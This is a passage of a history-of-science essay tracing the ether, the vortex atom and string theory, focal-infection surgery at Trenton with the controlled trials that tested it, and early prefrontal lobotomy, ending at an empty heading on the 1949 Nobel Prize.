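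George Francis FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 independently tried to keep the stationary ether by proposing that bodies moving through it shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). At the Earth's speed, a length of 11 metres would shrink by 55 nanometres. This would shorten light's round trip by 110 nanometres, exactly the difference Michelson and Morley had looked for. Nobody could measure the shrinkage directly, because a ruler laid alongside would shrink too.

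The contraction hypothesis was partly an auxiliary assumption made to save a theory, but FitzGerald and Lorentz also had a physical reason for it. The forces that hold solids together might be electrical, and electrical forces change when their sources move. Lord Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 looked for a side effect, checking whether the shrinkage made transparent materials split light into two rays, and found no sign of it. Lorentz then extended his theory so that almost no experiment could detect motion through the ether. He still kept the ether, but it was now very hard to say what observation could reveal it.

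### Einstein's theory of 1905

Albert Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that light in empty space has the same speed whatever the motion of its source. He derived the contraction from these two principles, as a consequence of how observers in relative motion measure lengths and times, and he called the ether superfluous.

Fresnel's fraction also follows from relativity, as Max von Laue showed in 1907. Two speeds u and v in the same direction do not simply add up in Einstein's theory. They combine to

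(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

For light in water, u is c/n. If v is the much smaller speed of the water, the formula gives very nearly c/n + v(1 − 1/n²). Fizeau's measurement therefore fits relativity as well as it fitted Fresnel's theory, although relativity has no ether for the water to carry.

In 1905 there was no decisive test between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's, because Einstein reported no new experiment and both theories gave the same results for the existing ones. Relativity had the advantage of deriving from two principles what Lorentz had assembled from several assumptions. Some physicists never gave up the ether. Kragh (2002) records in *The Vortex Atom* that Michelson, in 1902, fifteen years after his own experiment, was looking forward to a physics in which every phenomenon was a motion of the ether, and that J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, still called the ether the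 working system of the universe in 1937.

### From smoke rings to atoms

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was looking for a way to explain matter as movements in a continuous fluid that filled space. He disliked the usual idea of atoms as infinitely hard pieces of matter because it explained matter's properties only by attributing them to the atom.

The mathematics came from the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1858 had studied whirling motion in a perfect fluid, meaning one without friction. He considered a thin tube of rotating fluid, called a vortex filament, and proved three theorems:

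1. Rotating fluid keeps rotating for ever and stays in its filament, while fluid that is not rotating never starts.
2. A filament cannot end inside the fluid. It must close into a ring or reach the fluid's boundary.
3. The filament's strength, its cross-section multiplied by its rate of rotation, is the same along its whole length and never changes. If stretching halves the cross-section, the fluid spins twice as fast.

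In January 1867 Kelvin's friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him an apparatus for making smoke rings. Such rings soon fade because air has friction, but Kelvin saw that in a perfect fluid they would last for ever. Within a month he told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that Helmholtz's rings were "the only true atoms".

The theory had attractions besides the permanence of vortices. Two linked rings could never separate and a knotted ring could never come undone, so each chemical element might be a different link or knot. A ring would vibrate at definite frequencies, as a bell does, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular wavelengths. Sodium emits a close pair of yellow lines, and Kelvin thought its atom might be two nearly equal rings linked together. The theory also suited his religious views, because a vortex that nothing in nature could create seemed to require a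 creator.

Maxwell praised the theory's method in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1875. Other atomic theorists could invent a new force whenever they met a new phenomenon, but once a vortex atom was moving, the laws of fluid motion determined everything it did. Maxwell called the mathematical difficulties enormous and added that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique". But he saw that the theory had explained little so far, and he noted that it had yet to account for gravity.

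### J. J. Thomson's vortex chemistry

J. J. Thomson, who was no relation of Kelvin, made the most determined attempt to connect the theory with measurements. In a prize essay published in 1883, he calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly round a circle would stay in place after a small disturbance, but that seven would not.

Thomson took the number of linked rings in an atom as a measure of its valency, the number of other atoms it can combine with. His scheme implied that no atom could hold more than six others in a gaseous compound. Chemists knew of only one gaseous compound in which an atom held six others, a chloride of tungsten, and none in which an atom held more. FitzGerald later called the numerical agreement striking. But Thomson needed some arbitrary assumptions to fit other elements, and his scheme gave nitrogen and phosphorus a valency of one, which chemists knew to be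 wrong.

Some of the support for the vortex atom did not depend on vortices. Thomson calculated how iodine molecules break up when heated, and his results agreed well with experiment, but he acknowledged that much of the reasoning would hold for any theory of gases.

### Gravity, heat and sound

Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists would have to reject the vortex atom theory at once if anyone showed that it could not explain gravity. William Hicks, one of its most persistent supporters, derived an attraction between hollow vortices that pulsed in the fluid, but his formula also implied a negative matter that would repel ordinary matter. No one found a satisfactory explanation of gravity or proved that the theory could not provide one.

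Heat was a more definite problem. In the ordinary theory of gases, molecules share their energy equally among all the independent ways they can move. If there are f of these, the heat needed to warm a gas that is free to expand should be 1 + 2/f times the heat needed when it is confined. Laplace used this ratio to correct the speed of sound, and its value of 1.4 for air corresponds to f = 5. The vibrations of a vortex ring had offered a possible explanation of the spectra, but a ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, so the ratio should be 1 rather than 1.4. Maxwell pointed out in 1877 that such atoms would soon turn all their energy of motion into internal vibration, and that no amount of heat would then be enough to warm the gas.

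Spectra implied that every molecule had many internal vibrations, whatever it was made of, but heat measurements showed no sign of most of them. Physicists therefore could not count this discrepancy against the vortex atom alone. Thomson replied to Maxwell by denying that molecules share energy equally among their possible motions, and quantum theory later confirmed that they often do not.

Osborne Reynolds found a clearer conflict when he reviewed Thomson's essay in 1883. A vortex ring that gains energy grows wider and travels more slowly, so in Thomson's theory the molecules of a hot gas move more slowly than those of a cold one. Sound cannot travel faster than the molecules that carry it, so by this theory it should slow down as a gas gets hotter. But its measured speed rises with the square root of the absolute temperature. Reynolds called this a crucial test and concluded that the theory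 had failed it. Thomson had suggested a test of his own, based on how gases flow through small openings at different temperatures, but apparently nobody carried it out.

FitzGerald accepted in 1896 that Reynolds's argument ruled out thin rings in an otherwise still fluid, but not other vortices, since some spherical ones move faster when they gain energy. He also suggested that heavy atoms had thick, slowly turning cores, because if atoms were thin rings, a mercury atom would have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which was far too much.

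### Whether any experiment refuted the vortex atom

Kelvin gave up the theory chiefly for mathematical reasons. Helmholtz had proved that a vortex lasts forever, but not that it keeps its shape when something disturbs it, and an atom has to survive countless collisions. Falconer reports that ten years after proposing the theory, Kelvin had proved stability only for a single straight column. His general method worked when a vortex had the greatest or least possible energy. Some disturbances raise a ring's energy and others lower it, so the method could not settle whether a ring was stable.

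By about 1887 Kelvin had concluded that the rings were unstable and would dissipate. He later also objected that the theory failed to explain electricity, chemical forces and gravity. Thomson had quietly stopped using it by about 1890, and Hicks published the last serious attempt to develop it in 1898.

Kragh concludes that no experiment clearly refuted the vortex atom, and that physicists abandoned it from exhaustion because it made so little progress. This is right about the general idea, which covered so many possible vortices that a defender could always try another. It is less fair to Reynolds, who showed that the most developed version contradicted an existing measurement. His argument failed to end the theory because its supporters were not committed to any particular version.

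### The reception in Germany

German physicists had access to the same mathematics and experiments, but very few took up the vortex atom theory. Helmholtz never adopted it and did not mention it even in an 1881 lecture in London about atoms. Ludwig Boltzmann, a leading Austrian theorist of gases, ignored the vortex theory of gases. One exception was Oskar Emil Meyer, who thought vortex atoms promising and included them in his 1877 textbook on gases.

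The contrast with Germany suggests that evidence alone did not persuade the British. Kelvin's authority, Cambridge training in the mathematics of fluids and the theory's religious appeal also helped it in Britain. But the Germans' silence is weak evidence that they had better judgement. Many German physicists preferred forces acting directly across empty space, and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald objected to atoms of any kind. Gustav Kirchhoff said privately that he liked the theory and wished it could explain gravity. The most precise criticisms came from Britain, where Maxwell and Reynolds identified real faults. The mathematician William Clifford added that a creator would have had to set at least 63 different forms of ring in motion, one for each known element, so the theory was less simple than it looked.

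### Knots, and mathematical elegance as evidence

Tait began to classify knots in 1876 to match them to the elements. He realised that simple rings would not vibrate in enough ways to produce the observed spectra, so he needed complicated knots. He then had to ask why the simpler knots did not exist as elements too. By 1884 he was publishing on knots without mentioning atoms. Knot theory is now an established branch of mathematics with uses in quantum physics and biology. J. J. Thomson reused his stability calculations in 1904 for a model of the atom made of electrons.

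Supporters often praised the vortex atom for reasons that had little to do with evidence. The physicist Oliver Lodge wrote that one might almost dare to say "that it deserves to be true", and Michelson thought that it "ought to be true even if it is not". Maxwell liked its simplicity, which was a better reason because a theory with few adjustable parts is less likely to fit the facts by luck. But the vortex atom lost this advantage because only its assumptions were simple. Its equations allowed so many kinds of vortex that they could have fit almost any spectrum or atomic weight.

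Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, compares the vortex atom with string theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces. String theory's distinctive effects occur at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. Kragh finds that supporters of both theories shared a confidence that mathematics would lead to a final theory, and had the same difficulty calculating anything that an experiment could check. When he replaces "string" with "vortex" in a hopeful remark by the string theorist Edward Witten, the result could pass for a Victorian physicist's. He grants that string theory has a much larger following and no religious role, and he warns against drawing general rules from selected cases.

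The best reply to this comparison concerns gravity, which vortex theorists tried and failed for decades to derive. String theory began as a theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei, but its equations kept producing an unwanted massless particle. In the 1970s, string theorists realised that this particle had the properties expected of the one that carries gravity. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, describes this as turning a vice of the old theory into a virtue of the new one. Gravity was already known, so the result confirmed no new prediction, but the vortex atom had no comparable success.

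Rickles also argues that string theory's success in pure mathematics counts in its favour as physics. His main example is mirror symmetry, in which two differently shaped spaces give the same physics when strings move in them. In 1991 physicists used this to count certain curves on one such space and obtained 317,206,375. Two mathematicians had a different number, but they then found an error in their computer program and agreed with the physicists. Rickles thinks such successes are hard to explain if the theory is on the wrong track, though he admits that answering the objections requires major philosophical concessions.

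The vortex atom was a false theory of matter, yet it led to knot theory, which is a reason for caution about string theory's mathematical successes. The parallel is incomplete, because the vortex atom only gave Tait a reason to study knots, whereas string theory produced answers that mathematicians had not expected and could check. Even so, a correct answer about curves shows that the mathematics is sound, but not that the world contains strings.

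### Dawid's case for assessment without experiment

The philosopher Richard Dawid, in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), defends the use of what he calls non-empirical theory assessment. He argues that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before they can test it, and offers three kinds of support:

- Able physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none, which suggests that few alternatives exist.
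- Earlier theories in the same research tradition had similar support and later passed their tests. The standard example is the Higgs particle, which physicists proposed in 1964 and detected in 2012.
- The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

The vortex atom seemed to have the first and third of these. Kelvin defended it in 1881 by saying that "no other theory of matter is possible", but quantum mechanics, which nobody had yet imagined, later provided one. The match between six stable vortices and the highest known valency was a coincidence, but it looked like the kind of unexpected explanation Dawid values.

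Dawid can answer that his arguments are meant to work together, and that a failed search for alternatives means little unless similar searches have been reliable before. The vortex atom did not belong to a line of untested theories of matter that had later proved right. But a Victorian physicist could have placed it in the broader tradition of mechanical explanation. Physicists had already explained sound, heat and the motions of the planets this way, and many expected to explain everything else the same way. Judged by that record, the vortex atom was a reasonable bet. The support Dawid draws from past successes therefore depends on which earlier theories belong to the same tradition, and physicists have to decide that before they know whether the new theory is true.

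## Focal infection and the removal of teeth and organs

Focal infection theory held that a small, often painless infection, such as one in a tooth or tonsil, could cause disease elsewhere in the body. In the early twentieth century, many doctors blamed such infections for arthritis, heart disease and insanity, and tried to cure them by removing teeth, tonsils and sometimes whole organs. Doctors could test this theory far more easily than physicists could test the vortex atom. In 1922, researchers in New York compared mentally ill patients who had the operations with similar patients who did not, and found no benefit. The operations continued for years afterward.

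### Why germ theory made the idea plausible

Doctors linked bad teeth to general illness long before they knew about bacteria. Rattner (1920), in *Focal Infection*, quotes the Philadelphia physician Benjamin Rush, who reported in 1801 that extracting decayed teeth seemed to cure diseases elsewhere in the body. Later in the century Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch showed that bacteria cause disease, which suggested how bad teeth might make the rest of the body ill. Willoughby Miller, an American dentist who had studied in Koch's laboratory, warned in 1888 and 1891 that bacteria from the mouth, or their waste products, could reach distant organs (*Historical and Contemporary Perspectives on the Microbiological Aspects of Endodontics*).

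The theory also resembled things doctors already knew. Hilton (2024), in *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*, points out that fevers cause delirium, that doctors had connected poor oral hygiene with heart infections, and that tetanus and diphtheria bacteria do their damage through toxins. In 1913 researchers found the bacterium of syphilis in the brains of patients who had died of general paralysis of the insane. Since this serious mental illness was an infection, it was reasonable to ask whether others were too.

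According to a related theory, autointoxication, poisons leaking from the bowel caused illness. Arbuthnot Lane, who practised in London and was surgeon to the King, removed the colons of patients with vague symptoms such as tiredness, and about one in ten of them died, according to the James Lind Library's *Surgery for the treatment of psychiatric illness*.

### Hunter, Billings and Rosenow

The British physician William Hunter wrote about "oral sepsis" from 1899, and in 1910 he told an audience in Montreal that dentists were making patients ill by building gold crowns and bridges over infected roots. Fontaine (1920), in *A Clinical Study of the End Results of Some Focal Infections*, mainly credits Frank Billings and his co-workers, especially Edward Rosenow, with persuading American doctors. Billings, a dean in Chicago and a former president of the American Medical Association, wrote a widely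 read book on the subject.

Rosenow tried to explain why an infected tooth would cause arthritis in one patient and a stomach ulcer in another. He proposed that bacteria develop an affinity for particular tissues, and he called this "elective localization". He grew streptococci from patients' teeth and tonsils and injected them into the veins of animals, mostly rabbits. He reported that the bacteria tended to settle in the same organ that was diseased in the patient.

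If correct, this was impressive evidence, because each patient's illness predicted where the damage should appear in the animal. But other bacteriologists had trouble reproducing the results, and critics objected that he injected such large doses that damage in many organs was likely anyway. The experiments also could not show that extracting a tooth would help the patient, since bacteria that had already settled in a joint might stay there.

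Dentists were meanwhile using X-rays to find signs of infection around teeth that did not hurt. Bunting (1920) observed in *Focal Infection* that writers in dental journals agreed almost unanimously that such infections were a grave danger to health, but disagreed on what to do about them. Many dentists extracted the teeth. *The Slaughter of Teeth* (1920) acknowledged that reports of remarkable cures had added to dentists' enthusiasm and that physicians were beginning to complain.

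### Cotton's operations at Trenton

Henry Cotton took charge of the state mental hospital at Trenton, New Jersey, in 1907. He had worked under Adolf Meyer, who later dominated American psychiatry, and had studied in Munich with Emil Kraepelin and Alois Alzheimer. At Trenton he abolished mechanical restraints, opened a nursing school and introduced occupational therapy. He was dismayed that many of his colleagues considered serious mental illness hereditary and nearly hopeless.

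Cotton began removing patients' teeth in about 1916, followed by their tonsils. Many patients did not get better. His surgeon, Draper, in *The use of a colon-streptococcus anti-serum as a pre-operation measure*, explains that Cotton believed these patients must have further sources of poison and asked him to look for them in the abdomen. The staff went on to remove stomachs, spleens, cervixes and colons. Draper reported the results of removing all or part of the colon:

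| Year | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| 1920 | 59 | 18 | 31% |
| 1921 | 77 | 10 | 13% |

Cotton attributed the improvement in 1921 to a serum made by injecting a horse with bacteria from patients. He also argued that the insane were poor surgical risks because "they are all physically sick". Davidson, in *Bayard Holmes (1852–1924) and Henry Cotton (1869–1933)*, puts the total at 645 colon operations and adds that Cotton sometimes operated without consent or against the family's wishes.

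In January 1921 Cotton described his work in lectures at Princeton University, which he published as *The defective, delinquent, and insane* with a foreword by Meyer. The *New York Times* praised him as a scientific genius, and families from outside the state began to send him patients.

### How Trenton counted recoveries

Cotton at times claimed to cure as many as 85% of his patients. The New Jersey State Hospital at Trenton's *Annual Report of the Board of Managers* (1921) gives a lower figure and explains how he reached it. It covers the "functional" illnesses, meaning those without a known physical cause, chiefly schizophrenia and manic depression. Cotton took the number of these patients whom the hospital discharged during the year as "recovered" or "improved", and divided it by the number admitted during the year:

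304 / 459 = 66%

The average for the ten years before 1918 had been 37%, so the treatment seemed to have nearly doubled the chance of recovery. But some of the 304 had probably arrived in earlier years and so were not among the 459. A hospital can raise this rate by sending home more long-stay patients, even if nobody's health has changed. The rate also combined recovery with mere improvement, and Cotton's own staff judged both.

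The mix of patients had also changed, with private patients rising from 11% of admissions in 1916 to 45% in 1921. Families who could pay, and who had chosen Trenton for its new treatment, may well have sent relatives who were less ill or had been ill for a shorter time. In that case, more patients would have gone home whatever Cotton did.

Two of the hospital's social workers followed up the 459 patients discharged in 1918 to find out whether recoveries lasted. They classed 370 as recovered, although they had seen only 314 patients in person. Even a perfect follow-up could not have shown how many would have recovered if they had kept their teeth and tonsils.

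### The New York trials

George Kirby, head of the New York Psychiatric Institute and one of Cotton's severest critics, assigned this question to two junior colleagues, the bacteriologist Nicolas Kopeloff and the psychiatrist Clarence Cheney. They diagnosed each patient, looked for infections, and assigned every other patient to surgery. The rest served as controls, living in the same conditions under the same doctors. The researchers did not want to rely on records of earlier patients because they knew that hospital patients tend to improve when given any special attention.

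In the first trial the surgeons removed infected teeth and tonsils from 27 patients and left 33 alone. Kopeloff and Cheney (1922), in *Studies in Focal Infection*, reported that the operated patients did no better. Kopeloff and Kirby (1923), in *Focal Infection and Mental Disease*, described a larger series, in which surgeons also operated on some patients' sinuses and cervixes. Davidson gives the response rates:

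| Group | Patients | Recovered or improved |
|---|---|---|
| Operated | 58 | 38% |
| Not operated | 62 | 47% |

The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standard, these results are compatible with a benefit of up to about nine percentage points, but not with the nearly thirty-point rise Trenton reported.

The doctors had also written down a prognosis for each patient before treatment, and every operated patient who recovered had been expected to. Many of those with good prognoses had manic depression, which often lifts without treatment. Such spontaneous recoveries probably account for many of the cures at Trenton.

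The trials had weaknesses by modern standards. Patients were assigned to groups alternately, so doctors could foresee which group the next patient would join, and the people judging the results probably knew who had had surgery. The surgeons also removed no colons, so they did not test Cotton's full treatment. This omission matters little, because Draper himself found marked disease of the stomach or bowel in only 20% of patients. Most of the recoveries at Trenton must therefore have followed the lesser operations, which the New York surgeons did perform.

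Kopeloff and his colleagues also questioned the evidence that patients were infected. Cotton's staff diagnosed stomach infections by drawing fluid through a tube, but Kopeloff and Cheney found that most or all of the bacteria in it could have come from swallowed saliva. Draper thought it significant that over 90% of functional patients had infected mouths, but did not say how common such infections were among sane people. Mouth infections are common today. *Association between Endodontic Infection, Its Treatment and Systemic Health* cites a worldwide review that found an average of about one diseased tooth root per adult.

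### Greenacre's report and the hospital's protectors

The trials damaged Cotton's reputation among psychiatrists, but he kept his post and later made a successful tour of Britain. In the mid-1920s Meyer sent Phyllis Greenacre, a young psychiatrist on his staff, to examine the work at Trenton. She found flawed methods, chaotic records and falsified results, according to Hektoen International (2023), a journal of medical history. Many of the patients could not speak or eat properly because they had no teeth.

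Greenacre's report went unpublished. The James Lind Library commentary identifies Meyer as the person most likely to have suppressed it, and Hilton also finds evidence that Meyer helped to conceal its conclusions. His motive is unclear. He may have been protecting Cotton, his former pupil, or his own name, which was on the foreword to Cotton's book. He was probably not protecting a theory he believed, because he had criticised the autointoxication theory as early as 1896.

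The state had financial reasons to support Cotton. According to the 1921 report, he saved New Jersey about $167,000 in a year by keeping fewer patients at public expense and bringing in more who paid. Patients' complaints led the state Senate to investigate in 1925, but it found nothing wrong and praised these savings, according to Hektoen International.

Cotton lost the directorship only in 1930, partly because the authorities had begun to object to his profitable private practice. They still made him director of research. Emil Frankel of the state's department of institutions carried out a third investigation and was also severely critical, but his findings never reached the public. Cotton, who had removed some of his own teeth and some of his wife's and children's, died in 1933 still convinced that he was right.

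### Failure as a reason to operate again

Patients' families and other doctors shared Cotton's belief, so greed or vanity cannot fully explain this persistence. The theory could account for almost any result. If a patient recovered after losing a tooth, believers concluded that the tooth had been the cause, and if not, that there must be another infection. Rosenow (1919) wrote in *Elective Localization and Focal Infection from Oral Sepsis* that when removing one focus brought no improvement, doctors took this as presumptive evidence that the operation had been done badly or that other foci existed.

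It is fair to infer a second infection once, since a patient may really have two. But bacteria live in many parts of the body, so a surgeon who keeps looking will keep finding them. The theory could be shown to be wrong only when nothing was left to remove, and by then the patient had often died or had improved for some other reason. Critics later complained that psychoanalysis could also explain every outcome.

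The trials avoided this problem by comparing groups. When one patient did not recover, a doctor could always blame a hidden infection. But hidden infections could explain why the operated patients did no better overall than the others only if the operations had missed the important infections in nearly all of them.

Some supporters held to the theory even after their own children died following treatment. The Yale economist Irving Fisher sent his daughter Margaret to Trenton in 1919. Cotton had her cervix removed and gave her a bacterial vaccine, and she died of blood poisoning, probably because of the treatment. Fisher went on supporting Cotton's theories. Bayard Holmes, a Chicago surgeon, thought that schizophrenia came from a poison produced in the bowel, and in 1916 he operated on his own son, who died four days later. Davidson records that Holmes left the death out of his medical reports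 and continued to operate. Holmes's colleague Horry Jones lost his job when he could not reproduce Holmes's laboratory findings.

Hilton warns against judging these doctors by present standards and notes that Cotton began within the accepted science of his day. She considers continuing a treatment after evidence of harm worse than introducing it in good faith. On that view, Cotton's first extractions in 1916 were a reasonable experiment, although he should have had a control group. The colon operations are much harder to defend, even before the New York trials, because more than a third of the patients died in the first year.

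### The decline of the general theory

The New York trials tested the practice only for mental illness, and it lasted longer in other areas of medicine. About 80,000 British children a year had their tonsils out in the 1920s, many of them to prevent focal infection, and some died. In 1938 the American physicians Russell Cecil and Murray Angevine published an analysis of 200 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and found no consistent benefit from removing teeth or tonsils. Their conclusion was influential because Cecil had earlier argued that streptococci caused the disease.

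Hobart Reimann and Paul Havens reviewed the whole theory in 1940. They noted that people who still had their tonsils were no less healthy than people who had lost them, and that patients often still had the disease after the operation meant to cure it. They also noted that a suspected focus often healed once the patient's general health improved, which suggests that doctors had sometimes mistaken an effect of illness for its cause. *Focal Infection and Periodontitis*, a later review, quotes their conclusion that removing teeth to treat disease elsewhere was still "an experimental procedure not devoid of hazard". It dates the end of the theory's era to a 1952 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that made similar criticisms.

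The decline also had causes other than evidence. In psychiatry, focal surgery declined as psychoanalysis became fashionable, and surgeons soon had lobotomy as a new operation for mental illness. The James Lind Library commentary dates the real decline in removing tonsils, teeth and appendixes to the 1970s.

### What survives

Some diseases do begin with an infection elsewhere in the body. Bacteria from the mouth can enter the blood and infect damaged heart valves. A streptococcal sore throat can lead to rheumatic fever, in which the immune system attacks the heart and joints. Removing the tonsils may help some people with psoriasis, a skin disease that can flare up after a sore throat. In an Icelandic trial published in 2012, researchers randomly assigned 29 such patients to have their tonsils removed or keep them, and most of those who had the operation improved.

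Researchers have also revived the idea that gum disease affects the rest of the body. People with gum disease have more heart disease and diabetes, but they also smoke more, so only controlled trials can show whether treating their gums helps. The best results are for diabetes. In 2022 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, found that gum treatment lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by about 0.4 percentage points after three to four months. This reduction is modest but useful. However, an American trial of 514 patients had found no effect in 2013.

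Other trials have been less encouraging. Women with gum disease are more likely to give birth early, but in a trial published in 2006, researchers treated the gums of half of 823 pregnant women, and premature births were about as common in both groups. Cochrane's reviewers have found too little evidence to tell whether gum treatment prevents heart attacks or strokes.

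## Prefrontal lobotomy

Prefrontal lobotomy is an operation that cuts nerve fibres in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, to relieve mental illness. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced it in 1935 under the name leucotomy and received a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. By the mid-1950s, when doctors began to use drugs instead, surgeons had operated on tens of thousands of people. As with Henry Cotton's operations at Trenton, doctors could have compared treated and untreated patients from the start, but few did until after thousands of operations.

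### Crowded hospitals and few treatments

American mental hospitals admitted about 100,000 new patients in 1943 and discharged 67,000, according to Jansson's *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize* (1998). In 1948 the American Psychiatric Association put overcrowding at more than 50%, and its inspectors found 29 hospitals with no psychiatrist. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026) takes these figures from *Great and Desperate Cures* (1986), a history of lobotomy by the psychologist Elliot Valenstein.

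Cooper (2014), in *On deciding to have a lobotomy*, cites a 1943 estimate that someone who had spent four and a half years in an Ontario mental hospital had a 95% chance of still being there five years later. New patients were much more likely to leave. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* cites a study in which 72.5% of patients first admitted with schizophrenia between 1943 and 1952 went home within ten years. An operation performed early in the illness could therefore appear to cure many people who would have left the hospital anyway.

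The available treatments were drastic. Psychiatrists put patients into comas with insulin, or gave them seizures with drugs and, from 1938, with electricity. Some of the treatments worked. Electric shocks relieved severe depression, and Julius Wagner-Jauregg won a Nobel Prize in 1927 for treating syphilis of the brain by infecting patients with malaria, which caused a fever that attacked the bacteria. So doctors had some reason to hope that another dangerous treatment with little theory behind it might succeed.

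### The chimpanzees and the theory of fixed connections

At a neurology congress in London in 1935, John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen of Yale described two chimpanzees they had trained to solve simple problems, such as remembering which of two cups hid food. One flew into a rage whenever she made a mistake. After the researchers destroyed much of her frontal lobes, she made more mistakes, but they no longer upset her. Fulton recalled that Moniz stood up and asked whether surgery could relieve anxiety in people.

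Moniz later denied that the talk had influenced him. Kotowicz (2005), in *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz*, thinks a case that Richard Brickner presented at the same congress impressed Moniz more. Surgeons had removed a man's frontal lobes because of a tumour, and he seemed to keep his intelligence while his emotions dulled. The two cases suggested that such surgery could calm a patient, but neither involved the illnesses Moniz wanted to treat.

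Moniz theorized that healthy nerve cells constantly vary their connections, but that in mental illness some connections become fixed and keep producing the same thoughts. He believed that cutting these connections would free the patient from those thoughts. He added that the cells and fibres involved might look completely normal, so no brain examination available at the time could confirm or refute the theory.

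Kotowicz contrasts this with the work of Gottlieb Burckhardt, a Swiss psychiatrist who removed pieces of brain from six patients in 1888 and 1889. Burckhardt believed that local brain damage caused mental illness. Pathologists could look for such damage, and his theory lost support when they failed to find it. Moniz's theory could not be refuted that way, but it fitted poorly with his own reports. Cooper points out that Moniz expected the brain to grow new, healthy connections, yet reported recoveries only a week after surgery.

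### Moniz's first twenty patients

Between November 1935 and February 1936, the neurosurgeon Pedro Almeida Lima operated on twenty patients under Moniz's direction. He injected alcohol into the frontal lobes of ten. For the other ten he used a leucotome, a thin instrument with a wire loop that cut out cores of tissue when he turned it. Moniz reported all twenty as one group.

The patients came from a nearby psychiatric hospital with illnesses ranging from anxiety and depression to schizophrenia, and Lima usually operated on the day they arrived. Nobody died, and Moniz reported that seven recovered, seven improved and six stayed the same. He made these judgements himself, although he had hardly any experience of treating mental illness. Kotowicz's list of the patients' stays shows that eleven of the twenty left Moniz's clinic within nine days, and Moniz took no part in following them up. He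 had written up the results less than four months after the first operation.

Patients with anxiety or depression did best, and both conditions often improve without treatment. People with long-standing schizophrenia benefited little, if at all. Moniz then operated on eighteen more patients with schizophrenia, and described three as almost cured and two as much better.

José de Matos Sobral Cid, the professor of psychiatry in Lisbon, had supplied four of the first twenty patients. According to a review of Valenstein's book in The New York Review of Books, he soon disapproved and refused to cooperate further. Sobral Cid objected that the patients returned to him with diminished personalities, and that shock and injury to the brain had made them calmer. He also dismissed the theory of fixed connections as mythology. Anyone could have checked his main objection by observing the patients for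 longer.

Other doctors judged the results separately from the theory. One Italian reviewer called the operation "demolishing surgery" but found the results satisfying in practical terms. Kotowicz argues that Moniz's figures, especially the absence of deaths, helped persuade others to try it. One of Burckhardt's six patients had died after surgery, and another drowned soon after leaving hospital. But Kotowicz attributes the spread of psychosurgery most of all to neurologists and neurosurgeons, who were not psychiatrists but had taken an interest in mental illness. Within two years Italian doctors had reported hundreds of leucotomies.

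### Freeman, Watts and the transorbital operation

Walter Freeman, a neurologist in Washington, performed the first American operation with the surgeon James Watts on 14 September 1936. They called it lobotomy. Adolf Meyer, who had written the foreword to Cotton's book, warned at an early presentation that the operation might start "an epidemic of hasty human experimentation", but said he trusted the two men to follow up their patients carefully.

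When a patient's symptoms returned, Freeman and Watts often operated again, although this increased the risk of seizures and death. They preferred to operate under local anaesthetic and asked the patient to sing or count down from a hundred in sevens. If the patient showed no drowsiness or confusion, they often destroyed more of the brain, because they had noticed that confused patients did best afterwards.

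In 1946 Freeman began using a faster method. He knocked the patient unconscious with electric shocks, drove an ice pick through the thin bone above the eye and swung it from side to side. This transorbital lobotomy took less than ten minutes and did not require a surgeon, so Freeman could teach it to psychiatrists in state hospitals that had no neurosurgeon. Watts objected, and their partnership broke up. Fulton also criticized the method in a letter to Freeman.

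In a survey, C. C. Limburg counted 10,706 lobotomies in the United States up to August 1949, an average of about 800 a year. *Godfather of the Lobotomy* puts the final US total at 40,000 to 50,000, including about 3,400 in which Freeman took part, while the medical magazine *Proto* (2015) cites an estimate of 60,000 between 1936 and 1956. If the lowest total is right and Limburg missed few operations, nearly 30,000 took place after August 1949. Most of these must have taken place in the next five or six years, which implies about 5,000 a year. In England and Wales, more than 11,000 people had the operation between 1942 and 1954.

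### How doctors measured success

Most early reports gave the proportion of patients who improved or went home, without a comparison group. *Frontal Lobotomy*, a typical study of 107 patients at Fairfield State Hospital, reported that 57% improved significantly and 37% left the hospital. Across many such studies, about a third of patients improved greatly, a third improved somewhat, and the rest were no better or worse. About 3% died. The doctors who treated the patients usually also judged the results.

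These measures favoured any treatment that made patients quiet. A patient who stopped shouting or hitting the nurses could move to a calmer ward or go home, whether the illness had lifted or the patient could no longer care about anything. Doctors at Delaware State Hospital wrote approvingly of "quiet, placid, uncomplaining persons". Time's *Nobelmen* (1949) said the operation aimed to help the patient towards a better adjustment with his environment. Relatives sometimes noticed losses that the counts left out. A Swedish mother told the psychiatrist Gösta Rylander that her daughter was with her in body but that her soul was in some way lost.

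Some patients did benefit. Rose Thorner had spent ten years on a locked ward, attacking people and asking to be allowed to die. After a lobotomy in 1947, she lived in a lodging house, had many friends and volunteered in a hospital. The usual statistics could not separate recoveries like hers from mere docility, or from recoveries that would have happened without the operation.

Freeman's later results show why a comparison group was necessary. *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, his follow-up of 3,000 patients, reports that about 70% of those with schizophrenia were living outside hospital five to ten years after a prefrontal lobotomy. That is close to the 72.5% of newly admitted patients who went home within ten years. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts patients who were out of hospital and the second counts patients who had ever been discharged. Freeman had also come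 to believe in operating early, before the illness progressed, which would have improved his results even if the surgery did nothing.

### The 1949 Nobel Prize

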